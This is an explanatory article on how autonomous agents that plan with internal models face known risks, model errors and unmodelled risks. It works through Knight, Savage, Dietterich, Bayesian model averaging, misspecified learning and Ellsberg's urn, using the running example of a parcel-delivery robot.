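# Known risks, unmodelled risks and risks from model error in autonomous agents

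## The three kinds of risk and what separates them

An autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot or a program that trades shares, is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Many such agents plan by using an internal description of the world, called a model, to predict the likely results of each available action. They then take the action with the best prospects. The model lists the states the world might be in, the actions open to the agent and the outcomes that could follow, together with the probabilities and values the agent assigns to them.

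An agent's plan based on a model can end in harm for three reasons. The agent may have bad luck that its model already allows for (known risk). The model may include the right factors but have wrong numbers or miss a connection between them (model error). Or the harm may come from something the model leaves out entirely (unmodelled risk). Economists, philosophers, control engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether these are different kinds of risk and about which decision rule or safeguard each one needs.

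### Planning with a model

The standard account of such planning is Leonard Savage's, from 1954, which Formenti (2026) summarises in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a thesis on players who distrust their own models. Savage begins with a set S of states of the world, which together exhaust the contingencies relevant to the decision. He adds a set of consequences. An act is then a function from states to consequences: the agent picks the act, the world settles on a state, and the consequence follows. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts obey certain axioms chooses as if they held a single probability distribution p over S and a utility u for consequences, and ranked each act a by its expected utility:

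EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), summed over every state s in S.

That is the average value of the act's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Take a robot that carries parcels between two buildings by either of two routes. A trip by the short route is worth 10, in whatever units the owner likes, but the path is smooth and on 1% of trips the robot slips, which costs 500. The long route is worth a sure 4. The robot's list of possibilities for the short route has two entries, "slip" and "no slip", and the calculation is brief:

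- Short route: 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 5
- Long route: 4

So the robot takes the short route. The long route would be better if the slip rate exceeded 1.2%, since 10 − 500p falls to 4 at p = 0.012. At a slip rate of 1%, it would also be better if each slip cost more than 600 to repair. Both thresholds are only 20% above the values used here, 1% and 500.

### Bad luck, wrong numbers, missing entries

Q is the set of models the agent states, each a probability distribution over its list S. The robot's Q contains one model, which gives "slip" a probability of 1% and "no slip" 99%. A more careful designer might supply several.

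Known risk is chance variation within a model in Q. If the path really does produce one slip in a hundred trips, a robot that takes it and slips still chose well. Over 10,000 trips, its owner can expect to earn 100,000 and have about 100 slips, which would cost 50,000 in total. That leaves 50,000, compared with 40,000 from the long route.

In a case of model error, the true distribution is over S but is not in Q. Suppose the true slip rate is 3%. The short route is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, but the robot keeps taking it because it still calculates a value of 5. Over the same 10,000 trips, it now loses 50,000. The robot's list is complete, but one number on it is wrong. The model's structure can also be wrong. The slip rate might average 1% over the year, with the slips concentrated on frosty mornings. A model of whole weeks that treats every trip as independent would get the yearly total about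 right but badly underestimate slips on frosty mornings, when the long route is better.

An unmodelled risk is one that S leaves out. For example, the site's owner might install a barrier that descends across the short route, when the robot has no concept of a barrier. The robot's model has no state in which a barrier comes down and no outcome in which one pins the robot to the ground, so no slip rate can represent the event. A trip that ended under the barrier would count on the robot's list as a trip with no slip, so its value in the plan would be the full 10.

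The boundary between model error and unmodelled risk depends on how the world is described, which is a fair objection to drawing it too firmly. Suppose the robot's list of possibilities contains every possible recording from its camera. The list then includes footage of a descending barrier, and the robot's failure looks like an ordinary wrong probability. But the robot must also value what the footage shows. To do that, it has to sort recordings that end well from those that end badly, which requires something like the concept of a barrier. For any given description, the boundary is still definite, and the two sides need different repairs. Better measurement can correct a slip rate, but someone, or the agent, has to think of a missing entry before anybody can measure it.

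### From Knight to "unknown unknowns"

The practice of separating risks by what is known about them is usually traced to the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all. If a firm knew every possible outcome of its ventures and the probability of each, its losses over many ventures would settle into a predictable cost, like rent, and competition would eliminate its profit. The 100 slips in 10,000 trips are a predictable loss of this kind. Knight argued that profit requires a kind of ignorance that does not average out over many ventures.

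Knight distinguished three sources of probability. One can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer can work out the chance of a fire by counting fires in a large group of similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to expand a factory can only estimate, because the situation is so nearly unique that no records of similar cases exist. Knight proposed reserving "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable ones.

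Knight called the difference between estimates and statistical probabilities "a matter of degree only", though textbooks tend to present it as a clean break. He reasoned that no two buildings are quite alike and that hardly any decision is without some precedent. *Knightian uncertainty*, a 2021 article in the Cambridge Journal of Economics, also interprets his distinction as a continuum on which many real problems are mixtures. The robot's 1% could fall almost anywhere on it. The figure would be close to an insurer's if it were a frequency from 10,000 logged trips on the same path, but it would be an estimate if it were a designer's guess about a path no robot has yet crossed.

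Knight also weakened his own distinction by conceding that, when a person faces a single isolated decision, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person puts the estimate into the form of a probability and acts on it like any other. That seems right for a shaky slip rate, but it cannot be right for the barrier, because the robot has formed no estimate about it. Knight did notice such cases, though he gave them only one sentence. After listing five ways in which people differ in their handling of uncertainty, he added that "for completeness" one should perhaps include a sixth factor, occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

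The popular terms for that sixth factor came from Donald Rumsfeld, the US Secretary of Defense, at a press briefing in February 2002. When asked about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, he distinguished "known unknowns", the things we know we don't know, from "unknown unknowns", the things we don't know we don't know. Engineers had used the distinction since the 1950s, as Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) point out in *Unknowns, Black Swans and Keynesian Uncertainty*. They think Rumsfeld identified something economists had neglected, because both mainstream and dissenting economists mostly discuss uncertainties that people have already imagined and could at least try to put a probability on.

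Faulkner and colleagues' main example is roulette. An American wheel has a pocket marked 00, which a European wheel lacks. Two gamblers sit down at an American wheel. One has only heard of the European game, so 00 never occurs to her. The other knows both games but mistakes this wheel for a European one and dismisses 00 as impossible. Faulkner and colleagues hold that 00 lies outside both gamblers' "subjective space of possibilities" and would surprise them equally if it came up.

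In terms of S and Q, though, the gamblers have different problems. The second has 00 on her list with probability zero, which is a model error, and telling her that the wheel is American would correct it. The first gambler would not understand this information, because he faces an unmodelled risk. The original black swans were also a case of model error. Europeans had used "black swan" as a byword for the impossible since Roman times, until a Dutch expedition found some in Western Australia in the late seventeenth century.

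The roulette example also shows why the phrase "unknown unknown" is ambiguous. The first gambler knows that she does not know where the ball will land, so the next spin is a known unknown to her, even though her list of possible outcomes is missing one. An agent can likewise know that a question is open and still have an incomplete list of possible answers.

An event's rarity does not determine whether it is a known or an unmodelled risk either. Kay (2016), in *Radical uncertainty*, distinguishes improbable events in the tail of a known distribution from extreme events that nobody had imagined, and argues that crises usually come from the unimagined ones. A one-in-a-million slip that sends the robot into a canal is a known risk if the model includes it with the right probability. A barrier that the model omits is an unmodelled risk, even if it comes down every afternoon at four.

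### Dietterich's argument that models stay incomplete

Thomas Dietterich brought this vocabulary into AI in his presidential address to the AAAI, the field's main scholarly association. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) defines known unknowns as uncertain aspects of the world that the computer can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns as aspects that the system's models do not capture. He uses the same terms to describe the history of AI. From 1958 to 1984, researchers worked on known knowns, such as chess, theorem proving and toy worlds of blocks, where any uncertainty came from unfinished computation and deeper search could remove it. Around 1980 they turned to problems such as medical diagnosis, in which a program must infer a disease from symptoms, and probability theory became the dominant tool. He believed that a third period had begun, in which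 systems would have to cope with what their models omit.

He lists five things that a high-stakes AI system must withstand:

- mistakes by its human operators;
- misspecified goals, as when a passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as soon as possible and the car takes the order literally;
- cyberattack;
- errors in its model of the world, meaning places where the model is explicitly incorrect;
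- aspects of the world that it does not model at all.

Dietterich's list separates wrong models from unmodelled aspects, and his address concentrates on those two. His headings separate the categories a little less clearly. Under "known unknowns" he includes remedies such as robust optimisation, which protects a plan against wrong numbers in the model, so the label covers model error as well as known risk. He is most interested in the unmodelled aspects because he thinks they would remain even if engineers dealt with the other four entries.

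Dietterich first argues that nobody can build a complete model, and cites two old problems in AI. The qualification problem is that nobody can list every precondition of an action. A car starts if it has fuel, a charged battery and working parts, but also, in the traditional example, only if there is no potato in the tail pipe. Similarly, the robot's short route delivers the parcel only if no barrier descends, no one has dug up the path, no dog blocks the way, and so on indefinitely. The ramification problem is that nobody can list every consequence of an action. When the robot crosses the path, it may do more than deliver the parcel, such as frighten a dog.

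An entry for "anything else" would complete the list of risks on paper, but it would lack the details a planner needs, especially how bad the outcome would be and which actions would avoid it.

His other answer is that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible. In what he calls a rough summary of machine learning theory, the error rate is proportional to the model's complexity divided by the amount of training data. A model ten times as complex therefore needs about ten times the data to keep the same error rate. Suppose the robot's designer wants a separate slip rate for each combination of four kinds of weather, three floor surfaces and five parcel weights, which makes 60 rates instead of one. If the robot slips on 1% of trips in each combination, seeing even ten slips in each takes about 1,000 trips, or 60,000 in all, and the model would still not include a barrier.

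The argument about enumeration seems stronger than the one about data. The data argument is a rule of thumb that weakens somewhat as data becomes easier to collect, but no number of trips logged before the barrier was installed would add the barrier to the list. Either argument is enough to support Dietterich's conclusion that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model.

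He adds that planning can make matters worse. An optimiser's best solution often lies at the edge of what the model permits, where the model is most likely to be wrong. Even in the robot's small world, if ten short routes are equally slippery in reality but the model has a slightly wrong slip rate for each, the robot will choose the one whose danger its designer underestimated most.

### The economists' division

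Economists also divide uncertainty into three parts, which do not quite match the three above. The division goes back to work by Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci, notably *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (2016). Their 2017 lecture slides, *Risk, Ambiguity and Model Misspecification*, define each part. Risk is uncertainty within a model, where the probabilities of outcomes are known. Ambiguity is uncertainty across models, where the agent has several candidates and does not know how much weight to give each. Misspecification is uncertainty about the models themselves, all of which may have flaws that the agent cannot identify.

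Formenti restates the division with the set Q. An agent facing ambiguity does not know which member of Q is correct but assumes that one of them is, an assumption machine-learning theorists call realizability. An agent facing misspecification allows that the correct model may lie outside Q. Most decision theory since the statistician Abraham Wald's work of 1950 has assumed realizability. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and derives a decision rule for agents facing misspecification.

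Ambiguity has no counterpart among the three kinds of risk. Suppose two surveyors inspect the path and report slip rates of 1% and 3%, and the robot has no reason to trust either more. Its Q now has two members, and the short route is worth 5 under the 1% model and −5 under the 3% model. If the robot could put a weight w on the 3% report, the short route would be worth 5 − 10w, and the long route would be better once w passed 10%. Ambiguity means having no good basis for choosing w. If the true rate is 5%, both surveyors are wrong, the short route is worth −15, and the robot's set of models is misspecified.

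| Where the truth lies | Robot example | Kind of risk, following Dietterich | Term in Hansen and Marinacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Q, and the agent knows which model it is | The rate is 1%, as modelled, and the robot slips | Known risk | Risk |
| In Q, but the agent does not know which model it is | The rate is 1% or 3% | No separate term; between known risk and model error | Ambiguity |
| Over S, but outside Q | The model has 1%, the true rate is 3% | Model error | Misspecification |
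| Partly outside S | A barrier descends | Unmodelled risk | No term |

Under ambiguity, the agent has the truth somewhere in its information, as it does with known risk, but it can still suffer the kind of losses that model error causes. A robot that plans on a rate of 1% when the true rate is 3% loses 5 a trip, even if its memory also holds a second survey with the right figure. The second survey helps only if the robot's decision rule uses it.

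The cell in the bottom row is empty because of how the economists set up the mathematics. In the framework of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the states are always governed by a true model, which is one of the probability distributions over S. To guard against misspecification, they surround Q with a protective belt of "unstructured" models, which have no scientific backing. These models are also distributions over S, so they can include any slip rate but not the barrier, which lies outside S. Formenti comes closest to filling the gap, in a footnote that likens misspecification to Savage's contrast between the "small world" a decision maker has spelled out and the "grand world" she has not, but the formal definitions in the thesis cover only the small world.

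Stipulating that the set of states S is exhaustive doesn't help a robot whose designers unknowingly left a state out. An economist might reply that a missing state is a sign of a badly posed problem, not another kind of uncertainty, which is fair as a matter of definition. In *Model Uncertainty*, Marinacci (2015) is open about making such stipulations. He takes the set of candidate models as given, and calls the assumption that a true generating mechanism exists unverifiable and in that sense metaphysical. Economists do study missing possibilities, but in separate theories of unawareness that use a different formal apparatus.

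Hansen and Marinacci (2016) describe a dilemma that applies to model error and is even worse for unmodelled risk. Someone who knew exactly how a model was wrong would fix it, but someone who allows for too many possible errors can say little of use about what to do. For the slip rate, a designer can take a middle course by allowing for a limited range, such as rates up to 2% or up to 5%, and the robot's choice will depend on which limit the designer picks. The designer can't set a range for the barrier until someone has considered that there might be one.

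## The view that one probability distribution can cover every risk

Bayesians hold that rational belief takes the form of probabilities, so they think a designer who doesn't know how wrong a model might be should assign probabilities to that too. The same method then covers an uncertain slip rate, a disagreement between surveyors and a list that may be incomplete. The agent gives every possibility a probability, averages over them and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

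### Why Savage's axioms lead to a single distribution

The best argument for this view is Savage's theorem. Savage assumed only that a person's preferences among acts satisfy seven axioms, not that the person has probabilities to begin with. Pawitan and Lee (2021) go through the main axioms in *On rereading Savage*. One requires that a person can compare any two acts and that the preferences never run in a circle. Another requires that someone who prefers one consequence to another keeps that preference whatever the state of the world.

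The most disputed axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which a person choosing between two acts ignores any state in which both have the same result. Suppose three horses, A, B and C, are racing. Someone who prefers a ticket that pays $100 if A wins to one that pays $100 if B wins must also prefer a ticket that pays $100 if A or C wins to one that pays $100 if B or C wins. The last two tickets pay the same if C wins, so adding C should not change the preference.

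A person who obeys all seven axioms must act on a single probability distribution, even for events with no track record. Pawitan and Lee explain how a bet can reveal a person's probability for an event. John names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if Donald Trump wins re-election, and Patrick then decides which of them buys it and which sells it. John's safest price is the one at which he would be equally happy to buy or sell. If that price is $25, his probability is 25%.

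The robot's choices imply a probability in the same way. With the payoffs fixed, a robot that is indifferent between the two routes is treating the slip rate as 1.2%, and one that takes the short route is treating it as lower. The robot has to choose a route even if its designer insists that nobody knows the rate. Pawitan and Lee conclude that anyone who accepts the axioms must treat all uncertainty like ordinary probability, which makes Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty unnecessary.

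Savage meant the axioms as a standard for choice, much like the laws of logic. When the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to two questions about gambles were inconsistent, Savage changed his answers and kept the axioms. The statistician Dennis Lindley used to demand that critics name the axiom they reject. Many name the sure-thing principle, because of Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment about an urn with unknown proportions of coloured balls.

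### Averaging over models

Savage's theory can represent a good deal of ignorance by adding states. In his own example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth, which may be rotten. For a cook who also doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelette, Savage replaced the two states, good and rotten, with four, one for each combination of the egg's condition and the answer to that question.

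Doubt about a model can become part of the state in the same way. When the two surveyors report slip rates of 1% and 3%, a Bayesian robot must give each report a weight, say a half. The average slip rate is then 2%, so the short route is worth 10 − 10 = 0 and the robot takes the long route. This procedure is called model averaging.

The weights then change with experience. Suppose the owner sends the robot over the short route 400 times as a trial and it slips four times. By Bayes' rule, each slip multiplies the odds in favour of the 3% report by three, and each safe crossing multiplies them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After the trial, the odds are about 40 to 1 in favour of the 1% report. The short route is now worth 4.76, and the robot switches to it.

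Enough data can outweigh the starting weights. If the robot keeps slipping once in a hundred crossings, it needs about 240 crossings to change its choice when it starts at even odds, and about 480 when it starts at nine to one in favour of the 3% report. As Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, the mathematician Joseph Doob proved more generally that a Bayesian's beliefs will close in on the truth if the data are rich enough to identify it and the truth is among the possibilities the Bayesian started with. The second condition is called realizability, and most of the problems with the Bayesian view come from it.

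### A formula for flawed arguments

A Bayesian can also put a probability on the whole model being unsound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to expert assessments of catastrophic risks. A safety report that puts a disaster at one in a billion has calculated the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. A reader who wants the probability of the disaster, X, without that assumption needs a longer sum:

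P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)

Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. They suppose that the report has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is, the disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance that the report is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. If the disaster did occur, the likely explanation would be a flaw in the report.

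For the robot, let X be a trip that costs 500, and suppose there is a 5% chance that its model of the short route is unsound, in which case 10% of trips end that way:

- Chance of the loss: 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%
- Short route: 10 − 0.0145 × 500 = 2.75
- Long route: 4

The robot now takes the long route, though nobody has found anything wrong with its model. Any doubt about the model above about 2.2% would have been enough to make it switch.

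The 5% is a guess, but records of past mistakes can inform such guesses. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have strong reasons to be careful. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

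"Probing the Improbable" takes the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as its main test case, but it also examines a safety analysis for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Some people feared that the American machine might produce a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same matter. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument as a whole would have about a 0.3% chance of error, which is far higher than the risk it estimated. The analysis also relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars had survived natural collisions for billions of years, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this flaw in 2005, when the collider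 had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless.

One objection is that a flaw could as easily mean the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues reply that when a report gives a risk of one in a billion, almost any other number is higher. That reply holds for colliders but less well for the robot, because if its model is flawed, the true slip rate might just as well be 0.2%. With a 5% chance that the model is unsound, the robot's choice changes only if more than 5% of trips under an unsound model end in the loss, and no one has measured that percentage. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is the hardest term to estimate. Formenti reports a broader objection from Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, who argue that where there are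 neither frequencies nor symmetries to go on, any particular probability is arbitrary, and it may be more rational to admit that than to pick one for the sake of consistency.

Doubt of this kind need not forbid everything, because independent checks can reduce it. Suppose a separate team surveys the short route by other methods, also reports 1% and has the same 5% chance of being unsound. If the two teams' errors are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. The chance of the loss falls to about 1.02%, the short route is worth 4.89, and the robot can use it again.

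Independent checks are hard to get for unmodelled risks. Before physicists knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth, Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Other physicists could have repeated his calculation without correcting it, because none of them knew about the missing source of heat. Similarly, a second survey team would not correct the first if neither had heard of automatic barriers.

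Someone also has to specify X to use the formula. If X is "the trip costs 500", a descending barrier counts towards X whether or not anyone has thought of barriers. The formula can therefore allow for unforeseen causes of a foreseen harm, but an unforeseen kind of harm, such as the robot injuring a child, would need a separate X.

### Probabilities for outcomes nobody has seen

An agent can estimate the probability that the next thing it meets will be new, even if it has never conceived of that thing. Rules for doing this date back to at least 1838, when the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed one. Later versions came from work on population genetics and on estimating how many species remain undiscovered. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) shows that these rules fit within the Bayesian framework.

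Schipper's trick is to describe events without naming the things in them. An agent that can't say "a barrier will come down" can still say "the third incident will be of the same kind as the first" or "the fourth will be of a new kind", and it can bet on such statements. Suppose the agent also thinks that the order of events carries no information, so that a repeat followed by a novelty is as likely as a novelty followed by a repeat. Suppose, too, that its probability of a novelty depends only on the number of observations, T, and the number of kinds seen so far, k, while its probability of each known kind depends only on T and how often that kind has turned up. The statistician Sandy Zabell proved that its predictions must then follow a formula with two parameters, θ and α:

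- Chance that the next observation is new: (αk + θ) / (T + θ)
- Chance that it is of a known kind seen n times: (n − α) / (T + θ)

A larger θ means the agent expects more novelty at the start, and a larger α means it learns more from past novelty. De Morgan's rule has θ = 1 and α = 0. A rule that the geneticist Warren Ewens published in 1972 allows other values of θ.

Say the robot's log has 20 incidents: 14 slips, five encounters with dogs and one jammed wheel. De Morgan's rule gives a 1/21 chance, about 4.8%, that the next incident will be of a new kind. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the chance is 2.5/21, or 11.9%, and the remaining probability goes to slips (64.3%), dogs (21.4%) and jammed wheels (2.4%). The two rules differ more if the 20 incidents were of many kinds:

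| Rule | Chance of a new kind after 20 incidents of 3 kinds | After 20 incidents of 10 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| De Morgan (θ = 1, α = 0) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Ewens (θ = 2, α = 0) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Two-parameter (θ = 1, α = 0.5) | 11.9% | 28.6% |

The last rule seems the most sensible for a robot in an unfamiliar place, since a site that has already produced ten kinds of trouble will probably produce new kinds. All three rules leave the relative odds of the known kinds unchanged when a new one appears, a property called reverse Bayesianism.

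This answers the charge that a Bayesian can say nothing about outcomes no one has thought of, but the answer is of limited use because a planner also needs to know how bad those outcomes would be. Suppose the robot has made 2,000 trips by the short route, all ending in either delivery or a slip. De Morgan's rule puts the chance of some third outcome on the next trip at 1 in 2,001. If the long route really is worth a sure 4, the robot should switch to it only if the unknown outcome would bring an average loss of about 2,000, as much as four slips. The rule provides no estimate of that loss.

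The rules also assume that the agent keeps sampling from the same source in the same way. That's reasonable for a naturalist netting butterflies in one forest, but less so for a robot on a site whose owner can install new machinery overnight.

### Savage's small worlds

*On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) points out that Savage himself called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside what he called a small world. In a small world, a person can think through every decision that might arise and every piece of information that might come in. Savage thought that even planning a picnic was too big a task to treat fully in this way. People have to isolate simplified problems, and he had no general rule for how to do it.

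Binmore explains the restriction by noting that the axioms demand only consistency. Someone whose gut feelings lead to inconsistent bets can revise those feelings until they agree, as Savage did after Allais pointed out his inconsistency. The probabilities come from this revision, which requires going through the possible cases beforehand. In a large world, nobody can list the future evidence, let alone check their reactions to it, and consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Binmore compares Bayesians who ignore this to people who insist on using Euclid's geometry for large triangles on the Earth's surface, whose angles can add up to much more than 180 degrees.

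He accepts Bayesian methods in games, where the rules fix the possibilities, and in problems where the starting probabilities have worked well in similar cases before. The robot's two routes with known slip rates make a small world of this kind, but the site it drives through, with its dogs, contractors and new barriers, does not.

A Bayesian could correctly reply that every theory of choice has to simplify, and that an agent in a large world must still act. But this doesn't settle how badly an agent can go wrong by treating a small world as the whole one, and there are theorems about that question.

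### Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk studied what happens to Bayesian learning when realizability fails. Roughly, the learner ends up believing whichever hypothesis is least wrong. "Least wrong" here means having the smallest relative entropy from the truth, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Gelman and Shalizi give an approximate formula for the weight on a hypothesis h after n observations:

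weight(h) ≈ starting weight(h) × exp(−n × [d(h) − d*])

Here d(h) is the relative entropy of the truth from h, and d* is the smallest value among the hypotheses considered. Every hypothesis except the best loses weight exponentially fast, no matter how far the best one is from the truth.

Suppose the true slip rate on the short route is 3%, but the robot's designer has given it only two hypotheses, 0.5% for a good path and 10% for a bad one. The robot starts with even odds, and the owner makes it cross 2,000 times before letting it choose. d is 0.0291 for the 0.5% hypothesis and 0.0365 for the 10% one. The difference is about 0.0075 per crossing, or 14.9 over all 2,000. After an average run, which has 60 slips, the odds in favour of 0.5% are exp(14.9), or about 3 million to one.

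The robot now values the short route at 7.5 a trip, but it actually loses 5 a trip there, while the long route would earn 4. Further trips on average make the robot more certain of 0.5%, so it will keep taking the short route. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that this problem is general, because more data remove the effect of a badly chosen starting weight but generally don't fix a wrong model.

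The robot's certainty is also fragile. Under these two hypotheses, each slip multiplies the odds for 10% by 20, so a few extra slips can reverse the conclusion. After 68 slips in 2,000 crossings, the robot would favour the 10% hypothesis by about 19,000 to one. About 27% of runs of that length would have at least 65 slips, enough to favour 10%. Two identical robots could therefore cross the same path 2,000 times each and become confident in different hypotheses, both wrong. After 20,000 crossings, only about 2% of runs would still favour 10%.

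*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) uses a similar example, in which a coin is fair but the learner considers only two hypotheses, a 20% chance of heads and an 80% chance. Both are equally wrong, yet at any point there is at least a 32% chance that the learner is almost certain of one of them.

Grünwald and van Ommen's main result is that Bayesian learning can do worse than settling on the least wrong hypothesis. In their simulations, a learner had to predict a number from up to 50 input variables, only four of which mattered. The learner's models assumed the same amount of random noise in every observation, but about half the observations had no noise, with every variable at zero, and the rest had twice the average amount. The best available model used just the four relevant variables. The learner instead put most of its weight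 on models with far more variables, and over the first 100 or so observations its squared errors were about three times as large as they should have been. It also overestimated its own accuracy. With 100 input variables it took even longer to recover, and Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many it never would. When the noise was constant, the same learner did very well.

This happens because Bayesian learning scores hypotheses by the probability they assign to the data. A blend of several bad models can assign the data a higher probability than any single model, good or bad. The blend then correctly scores higher by that standard, even though the models in it are poor at the task the learner was built for.

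Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to make the learner learn more slowly. Before applying Bayes' rule, the learner raises the probability of the data under each hypothesis to a power η, called the learning rate. At η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian learning, and at η = 0 the learner ignores the data. Their method, SafeBayes, tries a range of values for η. For each value, it predicts every past observation from the ones before it, using a hypothesis drawn at random according to the current weights, and it keeps the value that predicts best. The random draw prevents a blend of bad models from scoring well when its members predict poorly on their own. In the experiments, SafeBayes was far better than ordinary Bayesian learning when the models were wrong and usually only slightly worse when they were right. Choosing η by Bayesian methods instead of SafeBayes failed.

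They call their set-up "evilly chosen" and say that it is unclear how often real data behave this way. Slower learning would help the robot only up to a point. A learning rate of 0.4, about what SafeBayes picked in one of their examples, would cut the odds from 3 million to one to about 390 to one, and the robot would still take the short route. It would avoid that route only if the learning rate were below 0.17. Even then, it would do so because it was undecided between 0.5% and 10%, and it would not have learned that the true rate was 3%.

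Jewson surveys many other repairs, some of which replace relative entropy with measures of distance that are less sensitive to a few surprising observations. Which hypothesis counts as least wrong then depends on the measure, so the choice of measure needs its own justification.

### Checking the model and widening it

Gelman and Shalizi, both enthusiastic users of Bayesian statistics, think the remedy is to stop treating the list of hypotheses as final. They have never seen a model in social science that came close to containing the whole truth. So after fitting a model, they simulate new data from it and change the model if the simulated data don't look like the real data.

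In one of their own projects, for example, they studied how income affects voting in each American state, starting with a model in which it had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary between states. They found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states, such as Mississippi, than in rich ones, such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that any of their models was true.

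The same check would immediately show that the robot's model fits the data badly. At a slip rate of 0.5%, the robot would be expected to slip about ten times in 2,000 crossings, and the chance of 60 or more slips is below one in a trillion trillion. A designer who saw this would replace the two hypotheses with a range that allows any slip rate from 0 to 100%. If all rates start out equally likely, the average estimate after 60 slips is 3.05%, and the robot takes the long route.

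This is good advice, and it largely succeeds as a defence of Bayesian practice, but accepting it means giving up much of the view that one distribution can cover every risk. Gelman and Shalizi say that the checking is not itself Bayesian. The robot's probabilities gave no sign of trouble, and only a comparison from outside them revealed it. The check also came after 60 slips, at a cost of 30,000. And a check finds only the kind of misfit it tests for, so counting slips will not reveal a barrier.

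A Bayesian could try to make model checking part of the updating by including a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on my list", from the start. To update its probability, the robot needs its likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data if the truth is not on the list. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that anyone can calculate this, and add that even if someone could, the effect on the other probabilities would generally be large.

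One way to supply a number is for the designer to let the catch-all stand for "any slip rate, all equally likely". Sixty slips in 2,000 crossings are about 10²³ times as likely under this catch-all as under the 0.5% hypothesis, so even a catch-all with a prior probability of one in a million would end up far more probable. But this works because the catch-all is now a wider model of slipping, and it doesn't include barriers either.

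The designer could instead reuse the 10% figure from the flawed-argument calculation, but ordinary experience would then nearly rule out the catch-all. Suppose the robot starts with a 5% probability that its 1% model is unsound, crosses 100 times and slips once. That probability falls to about 0.004%, although those crossings provide no evidence about a barrier that the owner will install next month.

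Finally, the designer could keep the catch-all's probability at 5% by giving it exactly the same likelihood as the listed models taken together. But the probability then couldn't rise either, so a robot with only slip rates of 0.5% and 10% on its list could slip 60 times in 2,000 crossings and still assign that list the same probability as before.

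## The view that doubt about the model needs its own decision rule

Many economists and control engineers argue that an agent that doubts its models needs a different decision rule. They think it should prefer actions that would still turn out tolerably if the models were wrong. They object to combining the models into one probability distribution and maximising expected utility, because the combined distribution hides how little the agent knows.

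### Ellsberg's urn

The standard argument against a single distribution comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black and yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and four bets on its colour all pay the same prize:

| The bet wins if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
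| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability distribution fits both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. The preferences also violate Savage's sure-thing principle, since a yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each choice and so should make no difference.

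Savage had corrected his own answers after Allais caught him in an inconsistency. Ellsberg replied that many reasonable people have no wish to correct their answers about the urn bets, and that their behaviour is deliberate, orderly and easy to describe with a simple rule. In both choices they take the bet whose chance of winning they know. Formenti calls this defensible for a rational person, at least when the stakes are high. A Bayesian with no reason to favour black or yellow would normally assume 30 of each, and would then treat an urn that nobody has inspected exactly like one in which somebody has counted the balls. Formenti explains that Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler object to this step because it confuses symmetry based on evidence with symmetry based on ignorance.

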